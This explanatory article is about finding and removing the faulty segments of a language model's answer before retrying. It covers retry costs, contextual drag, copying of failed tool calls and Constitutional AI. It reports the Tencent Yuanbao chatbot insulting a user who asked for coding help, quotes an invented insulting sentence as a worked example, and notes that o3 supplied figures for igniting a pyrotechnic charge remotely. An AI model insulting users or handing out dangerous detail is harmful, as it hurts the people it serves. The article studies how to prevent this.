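# Finding and removing the harmful parts of a language model's answer before it tries again

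## How a language model writes, is judged and tries again

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Some of their answers are harmful or wrong, so developers often have a person or another program judge the finished answer. If it fails, the model writes a new one. The verdict usually applies to the whole answer, though the fault may be in a single sentence. Starting over wastes computation, and the new answer may repeat the fault. A system can instead find the segment that caused the failure, keep it out of the next attempt and save the rest. A segment is an unbroken stretch of text, such as a token, phrase, sentence or reasoning step, that the system can identify as the cause and remove as a unit.

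### One token at a time

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before each token the model reads its context, which means everything in front of it: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any earlier attempts and feedback, and the answer so far. From the context it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) gives the standard formula for a text of N tokens:

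$$P(w_1, \dots, w_N) = P(w_1) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_N \mid w_1, \dots, w_{N-1})$$

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. The prefix of an answer is its text up to a given point. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, which is why trying again can work.

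This loop never revises earlier tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes under this scheme as permanent, with an early error spreading through what follows. A model can apologise three sentences after a rude remark, but the remark stays in the answer and in the context, where it affects the probability of every later token.

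A masked diffusion model instead starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order, using the text on both sides, so in principle it can rewrite the middle of a text. In its plain form, it never changes blanks it has already filled, and developers have to add a step to let it revise them, as Kuleshov and colleagues explain. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes off-the-shelf models' unreliable self-correction to training that scores only the blanks, not the visible tokens.

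*AutoIndexer* (2026) presents a hybrid model that generates its tokens in strict order, but some of those tokens are edits to the displayed text. Once an edit deletes tokens, a mask hides them from the model for the rest of the generation, a mechanism that mainstream models lack.

### An answer with one bad sentence

At the start of January 2026, a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, complained that it had answered ordinary requests to debug and change code with "Get lost" and called one request "dumb". The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that Tencent apologised and said its logs contained no evidence of a human writing the replies. The company blamed a low-probability anomaly in the model's output. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) notes that the user had done nothing to provoke the insults. Tencent's explanation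 is at least compatible with how sampling works, because tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, and at that volume the model will sometimes produce improbable outputs.

In a similar, invented case, a user pastes in a script that skips the first row of a table and asks why. The model writes a 20-sentence answer that correctly explains the bug and gives a working fix. But sentence 8 reads "Only an idiot starts this counter at one." Sentence 15 reads "The same goes for the second counter, on line 40."

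To repair this answer, a system has to locate the fault, exclude it and rewrite the affected sentences. Locating the fault, which researchers call localization, means identifying the position of sentence 8. The system should also notice sentence 15, which contains no rude word and renews the insult only by pointing back to it. Excluding the fault means keeping the insult out of the next attempt by deleting it from the context, cutting it from the output or making it impossible to generate. Rewriting is necessary because sentence 8 also held a fact that the user needs (the counter starts in the wrong place), and the words "the same goes" refer to nothing without that sentence. The other 18 sentences can stay as they are.

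Repairing one part of an answer tends to affect the text around it. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to highlight the parts of an answer they disliked and had a model revise those parts one by one. They let the model edit beyond the highlighted words, because changing one word can mean adjusting the words around it or rewriting the clause.

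### What the critic returns

The critic judges the answer and can be a model, a classifier, a program or a person. In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer is also the critic. *LLMRefine* (2023) allows the critic's feedback to be a yes-or-no label, a number or free text, and assumes that any of these can be converted into a single quality score. Free text can hold the most information. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024), a critique gives the error's location, the reason it is an error and a suggested fix, so a correct critique removes the need to locate the error separately.

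A verdict is a label or score for the whole answer, such as "unsafe" or "wrong", and it does not identify which part is at fault. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If exactly one of 20 sentences is at fault, identifying it takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If any combination of sentences might be at fault, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible combinations.

A finer score helps less than one might expect. OpenAI's Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that went into the training of GPT-5. One component scores an answer's safety, s, between 0 and 1, another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale, and the reward is their product:

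$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose the debugging answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety (made-up numbers). Its reward is the product of the two, 0.18. A perfectly polite answer that barely addresses the bug, with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.18, earns the same reward. The separate scores distinguish the two answers but don't identify which sentence to cut.

People often disagree about exactly which words in an answer are at fault. When the annotators of CH-Wang and colleagues chose the better of two answers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the exact spans was negligible, though this is less serious than it sounds because nobody had told them to mark every flaw. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, also found low agreement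 on exact boundaries, but reasonably high agreement on whether a given sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim. Both results concern general quality and factual errors. For harmful text, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis...*, measured agreement character by character. It was 0.65 on comments that all five raters considered toxic and 0.48 when disputed comments were included. It is therefore probably safer to label whole sentences as faulty than exact phrases, at least when people supply the labels.

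### The credit-assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out how much each part of a process contributed to its final result. Blame is credit assignment for a bad result. The problem is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961 in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", using games as the example. A chess program makes a great many decisions but learns only at the end whether it won, so it is unclear how to divide the credit among them. Minsky quoted Allen Newell's doubt that a win, loss or draw alone gives a program enough information to learn anything in the time available. Giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another.

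Minsky described, as a warning, a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions, and whenever a sequence worked, it made each of those instructions more likely to appear again in the same place. The program learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding single instructions was unlikely to work well. Words in a text also depend on each other. For example, cutting only "idiot" from sentence 8 leaves the ungrammatical "Only an starts this counter at one".

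In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the term "credit assignment" has a narrower use. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as associating actions with their long-term consequences. Abram Demski's forum essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* uses the term more broadly, for any task where the aim is to use feedback on how things are going to improve a strategy made of interacting pieces.

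Demski argues that feedback alone is not enough to assign credit, which also requires a model of how the result came about. For example, low profits alone don't give a firm a reason to replace its head of sales. Managers can act on the profit figure because they know roughly where profit comes from. They can separate weak sales from high production costs, trace weak sales to poor quality, and trace poor quality to a stage of the production line. They may also conclude that a recession caused the low profits and change nothing.

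Some learning methods seem to get by without any such knowledge. A policy-gradient method credits every action that came before a reward, and the undeserved credit averages out over many trials. Demski accepts that this weakens the argument, but replies that the averaging seems to work only if the learner meets the same situation repeatedly. Demski is unsure about this and asks specialists for corrections. Whether or not the reply holds for training, it is strong for a retry, where there is only one answer and one verdict and so nothing to average. The model of the cause can be crude, such as a classifier that recognises insults, or it can be an experiment that samples several complete continuations, or rollouts, from the same prefix and counts how many go wrong.

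How badly can things go without one? Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, includes a small proof. A hidden coin decides whether an agent takes action A or action B. The visible text is always the same and the agent always succeeds. Now imagine two worlds that fit this record:

- In one, A would succeed whatever the coin shows, while B succeeds only when the coin picks it. A is better than B by half a success on average.
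- In the other, the roles are reversed, and A is worse by the same amount.

No method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can distinguish these worlds, or even determine whether the action deserves positive or negative credit. Resolving this requires restoring the exact state and trying both actions, which is often impossible for an agent that has already changed something on a live website. It is easier for a single chat answer because, with the model and its settings fixed, the visible prefix is nearly the whole state.

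### What training does with a verdict

Training adjusts the parameters that determine the model's probabilities, while a retry changes only the context. Developers first train the model on large amounts of ordinary text, then continue with some mix of the following.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and raise the probability of those answers, token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, along with a judge's choice between them. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers roughly as the judges would. Or they can train the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward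 model or an automatic test scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The whole-answer verdict causes the same trouble here as in a retry. In the standard set-up that Wu and colleagues describe, the full reward lands on the last token of the answer, T, and every earlier token gets zero:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

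Here x is the request and y is the answer. Some algorithms add a value model, which estimates from each prefix how well the answer is likely to turn out, and so passes part of the credit back to earlier tokens. The popular GRPO algorithm has no value model. It compares several answers to the same request and gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a bad verdict on the debugging answer makes all 20 sentences less likely, including the working fix.

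Zhang calls this a crude approximation but says it works for shorter texts. Texts from reasoning and agent tasks are often long. Answers run from about 500 tokens for school arithmetic to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and in one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a run that long, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

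### Wholly bad and locally bad answers

Some answers contain nothing worth keeping. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the model explains it in 20 polite sentences, the whole answer should be discarded, because the model should have declined. The debugging answer is also bad, but the request deserved a reply and most of the reply was good. Finding which segments are to blame is useful mainly for answers like that.

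The border between these cases is not sharp. Yuan and colleagues train models to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. One of their test questions asks for the exact electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could come from a fireworks technician or from someone who intends harm. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. In an answer like o3's, the harmful detail is spread over many lines, and removing those lines leaves a different answer with much less content.

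The closest counts of how often harm is confined to part of a text come from comments that people wrote. Pavlopoulos and colleagues took about 11,000 comments that earlier raters had found toxic and asked three people to mark the toxic parts of each. In the vast majority, the parts that at least two of them marked covered less than a fifth of the comment. But in about 5,000 comments, no two of them agreed on a toxic part. One of these comments complained about Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture, and its hostility lies in the overall message rather than in any single phrase that could be removed.

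At most, those 5,000 comments are toxic only as a whole, and the true number is probably much lower. Some raters marked different places, and others may not have found the comment toxic at all. In a separate check of 87 of the comments, a majority of five raters considered only 51 toxic. The comments were also short, averaging 208 characters. A 20-sentence answer has much more room for harmless text around a fault, so local faults may well be more common in answers of that length.

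A system can also make the opposite error, false blame, by marking harmless segments as the cause of a bad verdict. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that a harmless comment can contain words that are toxic elsewhere. An answer about the history of the word "idiot" would use it in nearly every sentence without insulting anyone, and a system that cut those sentences would be making this error. A verdict of "unsafe" alone applies equally to the bomb instructions and the debugging answer, so a system must decide whether the request deserved an answer before it looks for a sentence to cut.

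## Why trying again wastes computation and repeats errors

When an answer is judged harmful, resampling all of it discards the good sentences along with the harmful one. A second attempt is also more likely to fail than the first, both because a failure suggests the request is hard and because models tend to copy from a failed attempt that stays in their context.

### The cost of starting over

Suppose an answer has n segments and each is faulty with probability p, independently of the others. The answer is good only if every segment is good, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, the model must then write this many answers, containing this many segments, before one passes:

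$$\text{attempts} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^n}, \qquad \text{segments} = \frac{n}{(1-p)^n}$$

If the system redoes only the faulty segments, each segment needs 1/(1 − p) drafts on average, so the total is

$$\text{segments} = \frac{n}{1-p}$$

If n = 20 and p = 0.1, an average answer contains two faulty sentences, as the debugging answer did. Retrying the whole answer takes about 8.2 attempts, or 165 segments, while redoing only the faulty segments takes 22 segments in total. The ratio between these totals is (1 − p)⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which is 7.4 here and grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

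Other strategies fall in between. A system can check each segment as the model writes it and start over at the first fault, which takes ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p segments on average. Or it can wait for the full answer, keep everything before the first fault and have the model rewrite the rest. Each position causes p/(1 − p) rewrites on average, and each rewrite covers that position and everything after it, so the average total is n + (p/(1 − p)) · n(n + 1)/2 segments. The table gives the average number of segments the model writes under each strategy.

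| Segments in the answer | Fault rate per segment | Start over after the whole answer | Start over at the first fault | Keep the text before the first fault | Redo only faulty segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 24 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| 20 | 5% | 56 | 36 | 31 | 21 |
| 20 | 10% | 165 | 72 | 43 | 22 |
| 40 | 10% | 2,706 | 667 | 131 | 44 |

Locating faults saves almost no computation when faults are rare. But when an average answer contains two faults, locating only the first achieves about 85% of the possible saving (43 segments instead of 165, where the best possible is 22).

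Two earlier methods for making answers less harmful save computation by checking the text as the model writes it, so they can correct a fault without discarding the whole answer. CARDS (Bolian Li and colleagues, 2024) uses segment-level rejection sampling. The model writes a short segment, a reward model scores the text so far, and the system then keeps the segment or samples a replacement. In RAIN (Yuhui Li and colleagues, 2023), the model evaluates its own unfinished answer and rewinds to an earlier point if the evaluation is bad.

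### When the checks make mistakes

The figure of 22 segments rests on generous assumptions. The system always knows which segments are faulty, checking is free, and a new segment never disturbs its neighbours. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, worked out what happens when a check can be wrong. In their procedure, the model solves a problem step by step. The system keeps the first candidate for each step that passes the check, and it gives up on the whole task after R rejections at the same step. Let ρ be an upper limit on the probability that the check rejects a candidate, and α an upper limit on the probability that an accepted candidate is wrong. The probability that all N steps are correct is then at least

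$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

More retries reduce ρᴿ, the chance of running out of attempts, but not α, the chance that an accepted step is wrong. With 20 steps and α at 1%, even unlimited retries guarantee only a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance that every step is right. Guaranteeing 95% requires an α of no more than about 1 in 390.

This makes missed faults much more serious than false blame, at least in this calculation. Suppose again that 10% of segments are faulty. A check that catches nine in ten of them and never rejects a good segment still leaves at least one fault in about 20% of 20-segment answers. If the check catches every fault but also rejects a fifth of the good segments, no answer has a fault, and the number of segments generated rises only from 22 to 28. False blame can do other damage, such as deleting a fact that the user needs.

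Checking also takes computation. If checking one segment takes as much computation as writing c segments, the segment-by-segment total is 22(1 + c). The saving over whole-answer retries disappears once c exceeds about 6.4, even if judging whole answers takes none. A critic that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning about a 25-token sentence would put c well above that. Liu and colleagues add that a stricter check may use more computation per candidate or reject more candidates, so developers have to compare total computation at the same final success rate, which Liu and colleagues don't do in their own experiments.

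They also point out that a system should keep only what it has checked. Faulty reasoning can produce a correct intermediate result, and a system that checks only the result but keeps both will carry the fault forward.

### Some requests keep failing

The formulas also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this is usually false. Suppose a model fails on half of all requests 20% of the time and on the other half 98% of the time. Its average failure rate is 59%, which would suggest three failures in a row about 0.59³ = 21% of the time. The true figure is

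$$\frac{0.20^3 + 0.98^3}{2} \approx 0.47$$

Each failure makes it more likely that the request comes from the hard half. After three failures, that probability is 99%, and a fourth attempt succeeds only about 2.7% of the time, compared with 41% for a first attempt. A request takes 25.6 attempts on average to succeed, compared with the 2.4 you would calculate from the average failure rate alone, and nearly all attempts go to the hard half.

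Liu and colleagues' results on mathematics follow this pattern. They gave models two unrelated problems at once and counted an attempt as a success only if both answers were right. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, solved 19.6% of the pairs in one attempt, 36.8% within eight and 38.4% within 128. If every pair had been equally hard, it would have solved about 83% within eight attempts. Raising the budget from eight attempts to 128 gained only 1.6 percentage points, though the comparison is rough because the sampling settings changed between budgets.

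Some of the failed attempts may have been nearly correct. If a task contains two problems and each attempt has a 50% chance of solving each one, then at least one of three attempts will solve both problems 58% of the time, but each problem will be solved in at least one attempt 77% of the time. A system that could recognise and keep the correct half of an attempt would raise the success rate from 58% to 77%.

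You can't tell from a low score on the first attempt whether retrying will help. In the same work, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit addition problems in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved none of the base-7 multiplication problems with numbers of seven or more digits in 32 attempts.

If one sentence makes a request hard, locating and redoing only that sentence uses less computation per attempt but doesn't make failure less likely. For that, something has to change between attempts, such as adding information about what went wrong. The usual way to add it is to leave the failed attempt and the critic's feedback in the context.

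### Failed attempts left in the context

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that this practice makes retries worse, and gives a formula for the damage called the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. An agent must complete T steps, such as calls to outside software. On the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt the context contains its errors, and each step fails with a higher probability, ε₁. A whole attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ every later time. The probability of success within K attempts is

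$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applied this to a coding agent from the company Verdent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the agent solved 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 98.6%. To match the observed 81.2%, p₁, the success rate of each retry after a failure, has to be 11.3%. If each attempt has eight steps, the failure rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry, a factor of 7.1.

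This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang adjusted one unknown number to match one measurement, so a close fit was guaranteed. Differences in difficulty between issues fit the data equally well. If the agent could never solve 18.8% of the issues and solved each of the others 93.7% of the time, three independent attempts would also give 76.1% and 81.2%. Results from agents that started afresh each time also support this explanation. One of them, USEagent, went from 33.2% in one attempt to 49.5% in five, whereas independent attempts at equally difficult issues would have reached 86.7%. That gap is twice as large as Verdent's, although no failed attempt was in the context. Yang attributes it to variation in difficulty, which the model leaves out. Yang also inferred from Verdent's report that its three attempts shared a context.

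Separating the two explanations requires giving a model the same problems with and without a wrong draft in the prompt. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Contextual Drag* (2026) with 11 models on eight tasks, covering competition mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, code and a number puzzle. They tested the three proprietary models only on the mathematics. The drafts were real wrong answers from the strongest models with downloadable weights, without their hidden reasoning, on problems that these models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each tested model answered every problem 16 times each with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts. When they included a draft, the researchers told the model to check it step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a correct solution.

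In a separate experiment, the model was told explicitly, several times, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
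| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 48.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | not tested |

GPT-OSS-20B lost two thirds of its accuracy, while the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. This test had only ten problems, but the open models had similar losses on the other tasks, typically 10 to 20 points in mathematics and often more elsewhere. On the 2025 problems from two competitions, one wrong draft also lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about six points.

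Labelling the draft as wrong helped some models but did not eliminate the harm for any model in the table. The label made no difference for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with it than without it. The one clear exception was a set of general-knowledge questions, where five of six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. These questions are multiple choice, so the label may have helped by ruling out an option, but the science questions are also multiple choice and showed no such gain.

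A model can also recognise by itself that a draft is wrong and still be misled by it. Cheng and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the draft wrong, its accuracy on the AIME problems was 28.5%, far below the 51.9% it reached with no draft. The Nemotron models did recover in such cases, and on the mathematics problems they scored higher than they did without a draft. This comparison makes every model look somewhat better than it is, because it includes only the attempts that began with a correct judgement.

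Results from the number puzzle, the Game of 24, hint at the cause. The player combines four given numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, so each solution can be drawn as a tree, and two trees can be compared by counting the edits that turn one into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when Cheng and colleagues removed the sentence in the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. The models seem to follow the draft's reasoning as well as its wording.

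### Errors that accumulate

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple task to isolate the effect of earlier errors in a long conversation. The model receives a list of many common words, each with an assigned number. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier totals with prepared ones to control the share that were wrong. They then measured whether the model added correctly to the previous total at turn 100, even if that total was wrong.

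Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of past errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history contained no mistakes. But even these models became less accurate when the history was full of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of its context will continue a record of mistakes with another mistake.

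Qwen3 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 in this mode even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning never referred back to those answers. For models without this training, deleting the history also reduced the effect, but asking them to verify their own answers didn't fully remove it.

This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' *Contextual Drag*, where earlier errors badly hurt the performance of models that reason at length. The most likely explanation is that models use the context differently in the two tasks. In the addition task, the past errors are just numbers from earlier turns, which the model can mostly ignore. The *Contextual Drag* prompts contain a full worked solution to the same problem and tell the model to go through it. A retry prompt that quotes the failed answer and asks for a better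 one is more like the *Contextual Drag* prompts.

An error can do harm even if nobody points it out. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user suggests a wrong answer or fails to correct one that the model gave earlier. They use the term "pigeonholing" for the way such a context confines a model to a few answers. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistakes in the context reduced the performance of these three by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Across the experiments, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes grew from one to five.

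These losses are much larger than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Contextual Drag*. This could be because Nam and colleagues' prompts don't ask the model to check anything, GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers, and they capped Gemini's reasoning at 2,048 tokens. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The best models tested so far had small losses, which suggests that the problem shrinks with capability, but a prompt that presents the mistake as settled may still cause it.

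Nam and colleagues also trained small models on conversations with deliberately added mistakes, rewarding them for still reaching the right answer. When given bad contexts, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained the same way without the added mistakes.

### Why a model repeats the text that failed

A failed attempt and its error message contain both the wording of the attempt and the information that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effects of these separately in small models that call software tools, for example to look up a contact or create a calendar event. When a call fails, the software normally adds the exact call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue.

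Let C be the context before the failure, a the failed call and o the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as the fall in the log-probability of writing the same call again:

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o)$$

A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as its designers intend. A negative gain means that the record makes a repeat more likely. To split the gain, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, o′, which acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. This gives a copying term, for the effect of having the call in the context at all, and a meaning term, for the further effect of learning that it failed:

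$$\text{copying} = \log P(a \mid C, a, o') - \log P(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning} = \log P(a \mid C, a, o) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o')$$

The two terms add up to −G. If models identified the error and acted on it, the meaning term would be strongly negative and outweigh the copying term.

The gain was negative for all six models, and on at least 90% of the test cases for each, meaning that the failure made the models more likely to repeat the call. The gain averaged −17.4 on the natural-logarithm scale, or about −1.03 per token of the call, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the copying term was 11.67 and the meaning term 2.24, so the error message itself made a repeat slightly more likely.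 Gumaan suggests this is because the message names the tool and the argument again. Across the models, the wording of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect.

A second set of tests used faulty Python programs and the interpreter's real error messages. The meaning term was slightly negative, so the messages did push the models away from the faulty program, but the copying term was still far larger.

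Gumaan then varied how the context recorded the failure:

- Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no measurable effect, even when it named the argument that the model should have used.
- Quoting the failed call a second time inside the error message made a repeat more likely. So did a second and a third failure with the same call.
- An instruction not to repeat a failed call changed the log-probability of a repeat by +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.
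- Replacing the exact call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

A note saying only that the attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit comes from leaving out the failed text. The model may still need a diagnosis to find the right call, but this measurement doesn't test that.

The failure of the "do not repeat" instruction fits earlier research, which found that naming something in a prompt can make it more likely to appear, even when the instruction is to avoid it. If the same holds for harmful text, a retry prompt for the debugging answer should not quote "Only an idiot starts this counter at one". It would be safer to say that sentence 8 insulted the user and that the counter starts in the wrong place. This is an extrapolation from tool calls and code, and a chat model's training against insults may outweigh the effect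 of quoting one.

The size of the models is the most important limit on these results. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots. Within each family, the larger model copied less, so the effect was weaker. A trend line through the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate.

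### Clean restarts and filtered drafts

If failed text in the context causes repetition, deleting it should help. Yang recommends doing so. In the Context-Contaminated Restart Model, a clean restart always does better because contamination is assumed to raise the error rate. Gumaan found the opposite when a language model with 0.5 billion parameters worked alone on 24 office tasks, taking up to six steps on each.

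| After a failed call, the context contains | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Nothing about the failure | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting every trace of the failure led to by far the most repeats. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum, because a run has at most six steps and its first failure can't be a repeat.

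The two sets of findings are compatible because the experiments chose tokens differently and measured different things. Gumaan's model always took the most probable token. Deleting the failed call restored the context from before the failure, so the model produced the same call again. Cheng and colleagues drew tokens at random, as most chatbots do, so each attempt from the original request could turn out differently. They also measured how often the answers were right, not how often they matched an earlier one. A clean restart can therefore work well, but only if there is enough randomness between attempts. Even then, it doesn't help with requests that are too hard for the model.

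Reducing repeats didn't increase the number of solved tasks, either. Describing the failure halved the share of repeats, but the model solved two fewer tasks out of 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking the model from generating the failed call again cut repeats to 8% and left the number of solved tasks unchanged. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition but raised the number of solved tasks, and Gumaan could not identify why. Many of the remaining failures were unrelated to repetition. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the software expected a call.

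A system can also clean the draft instead of deleting it. Cheng and colleagues tested a three-stage method. The model first writes a general plan from the problem alone. It then reads the wrong draft and keeps only the steps that are correct and fit the plan. Finally, it solves the problem with the filtered draft in its context. On the GPQA science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% with the wrong draft to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored with no draft. Part of the gain came from no longer asking the model to check the draft in the last stage. Dropping that request alone raised the score to 26.7%.

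On those questions, filtering brought all six tested models to within four points of their scores without a draft, or above them. On one set of competition problems, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with filtered drafts and 80.4% with none, so the remaining steps may have helped more than starting over. But the method also gives the model extra computation and a plan, which could explain some of the gain. Filtering was less successful on a code task, where GPT-OSS-20B scored 49.7% with filtered drafts and 61.3% with none. The model itself decides which steps to keep, and it sometimes keeps a bad step or discards a good one.

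Having the model rewrite the whole draft before using it gave more mixed results. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 33.3% on the science questions this way, probably because the wrong draft was still in the context while the model rewrote it.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to train a model to start afresh. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 wrong drafts, each followed by a judgement that the draft was wrong and a correct solution that didn't refer to it. Another 40,000 examples had correct drafts, whose answers the model learned to reuse. With a wrong draft in its context, the trained model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but on the 2025 problems it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. With no draft, the model had scored 51.9% on both sets. The rejected draft stays in the context, as it does in many models that learn to retract their own text, so the training has to counteract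 the influence of text the model can still read. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

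## Critique-and-revise methods that rewrite the whole answer

Filtering a failed draft requires judging which parts of it are bad, and using the model itself as the judge takes the fewest resources. In most systems that do this, the model writes a draft, critiques it, and writes a new draft with the critique in its context.

The critique may concern only one sentence, but the model usually rewrites the whole answer, so it can make any of the good sentences worse. Suppose a revision of the debugging answer removes both insults, but each of the other 18 sentences has an independent 5% chance of getting worse. The chance that none of the 18 gets worse is then 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%.

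Critique-and-revise methods differ in who or what finds the faults in an answer, how precisely those faults are located, what the model can read while it revises, and whether it keeps anything it learns after the answer is finished.

### Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the loop to produce training data. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often gave harmful answers, and wrote 16 principles about harm. The procedure had five steps:

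1. Give the model a request designed to draw out a harmful answer, and sample an answer.
2. Pick one of the principles at random and ask the model to critique its answer accordingly, for example by identifying anything dangerous or illegal in it.
3. With the critique in the context, ask the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the revised answer, drawing a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
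5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the original requests paired with the revised answers.

They ran this method on 182,831 requests, about three quarters of them written by a model. They also trained the new model on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The training pairs contain neither the bad draft nor the critique, so the model keeps what it learned in its parameters, and the failed text can't influence later answers through the context.

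The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. A separate preference model, trained on human judgements, gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness but a lower one for helpfulness.

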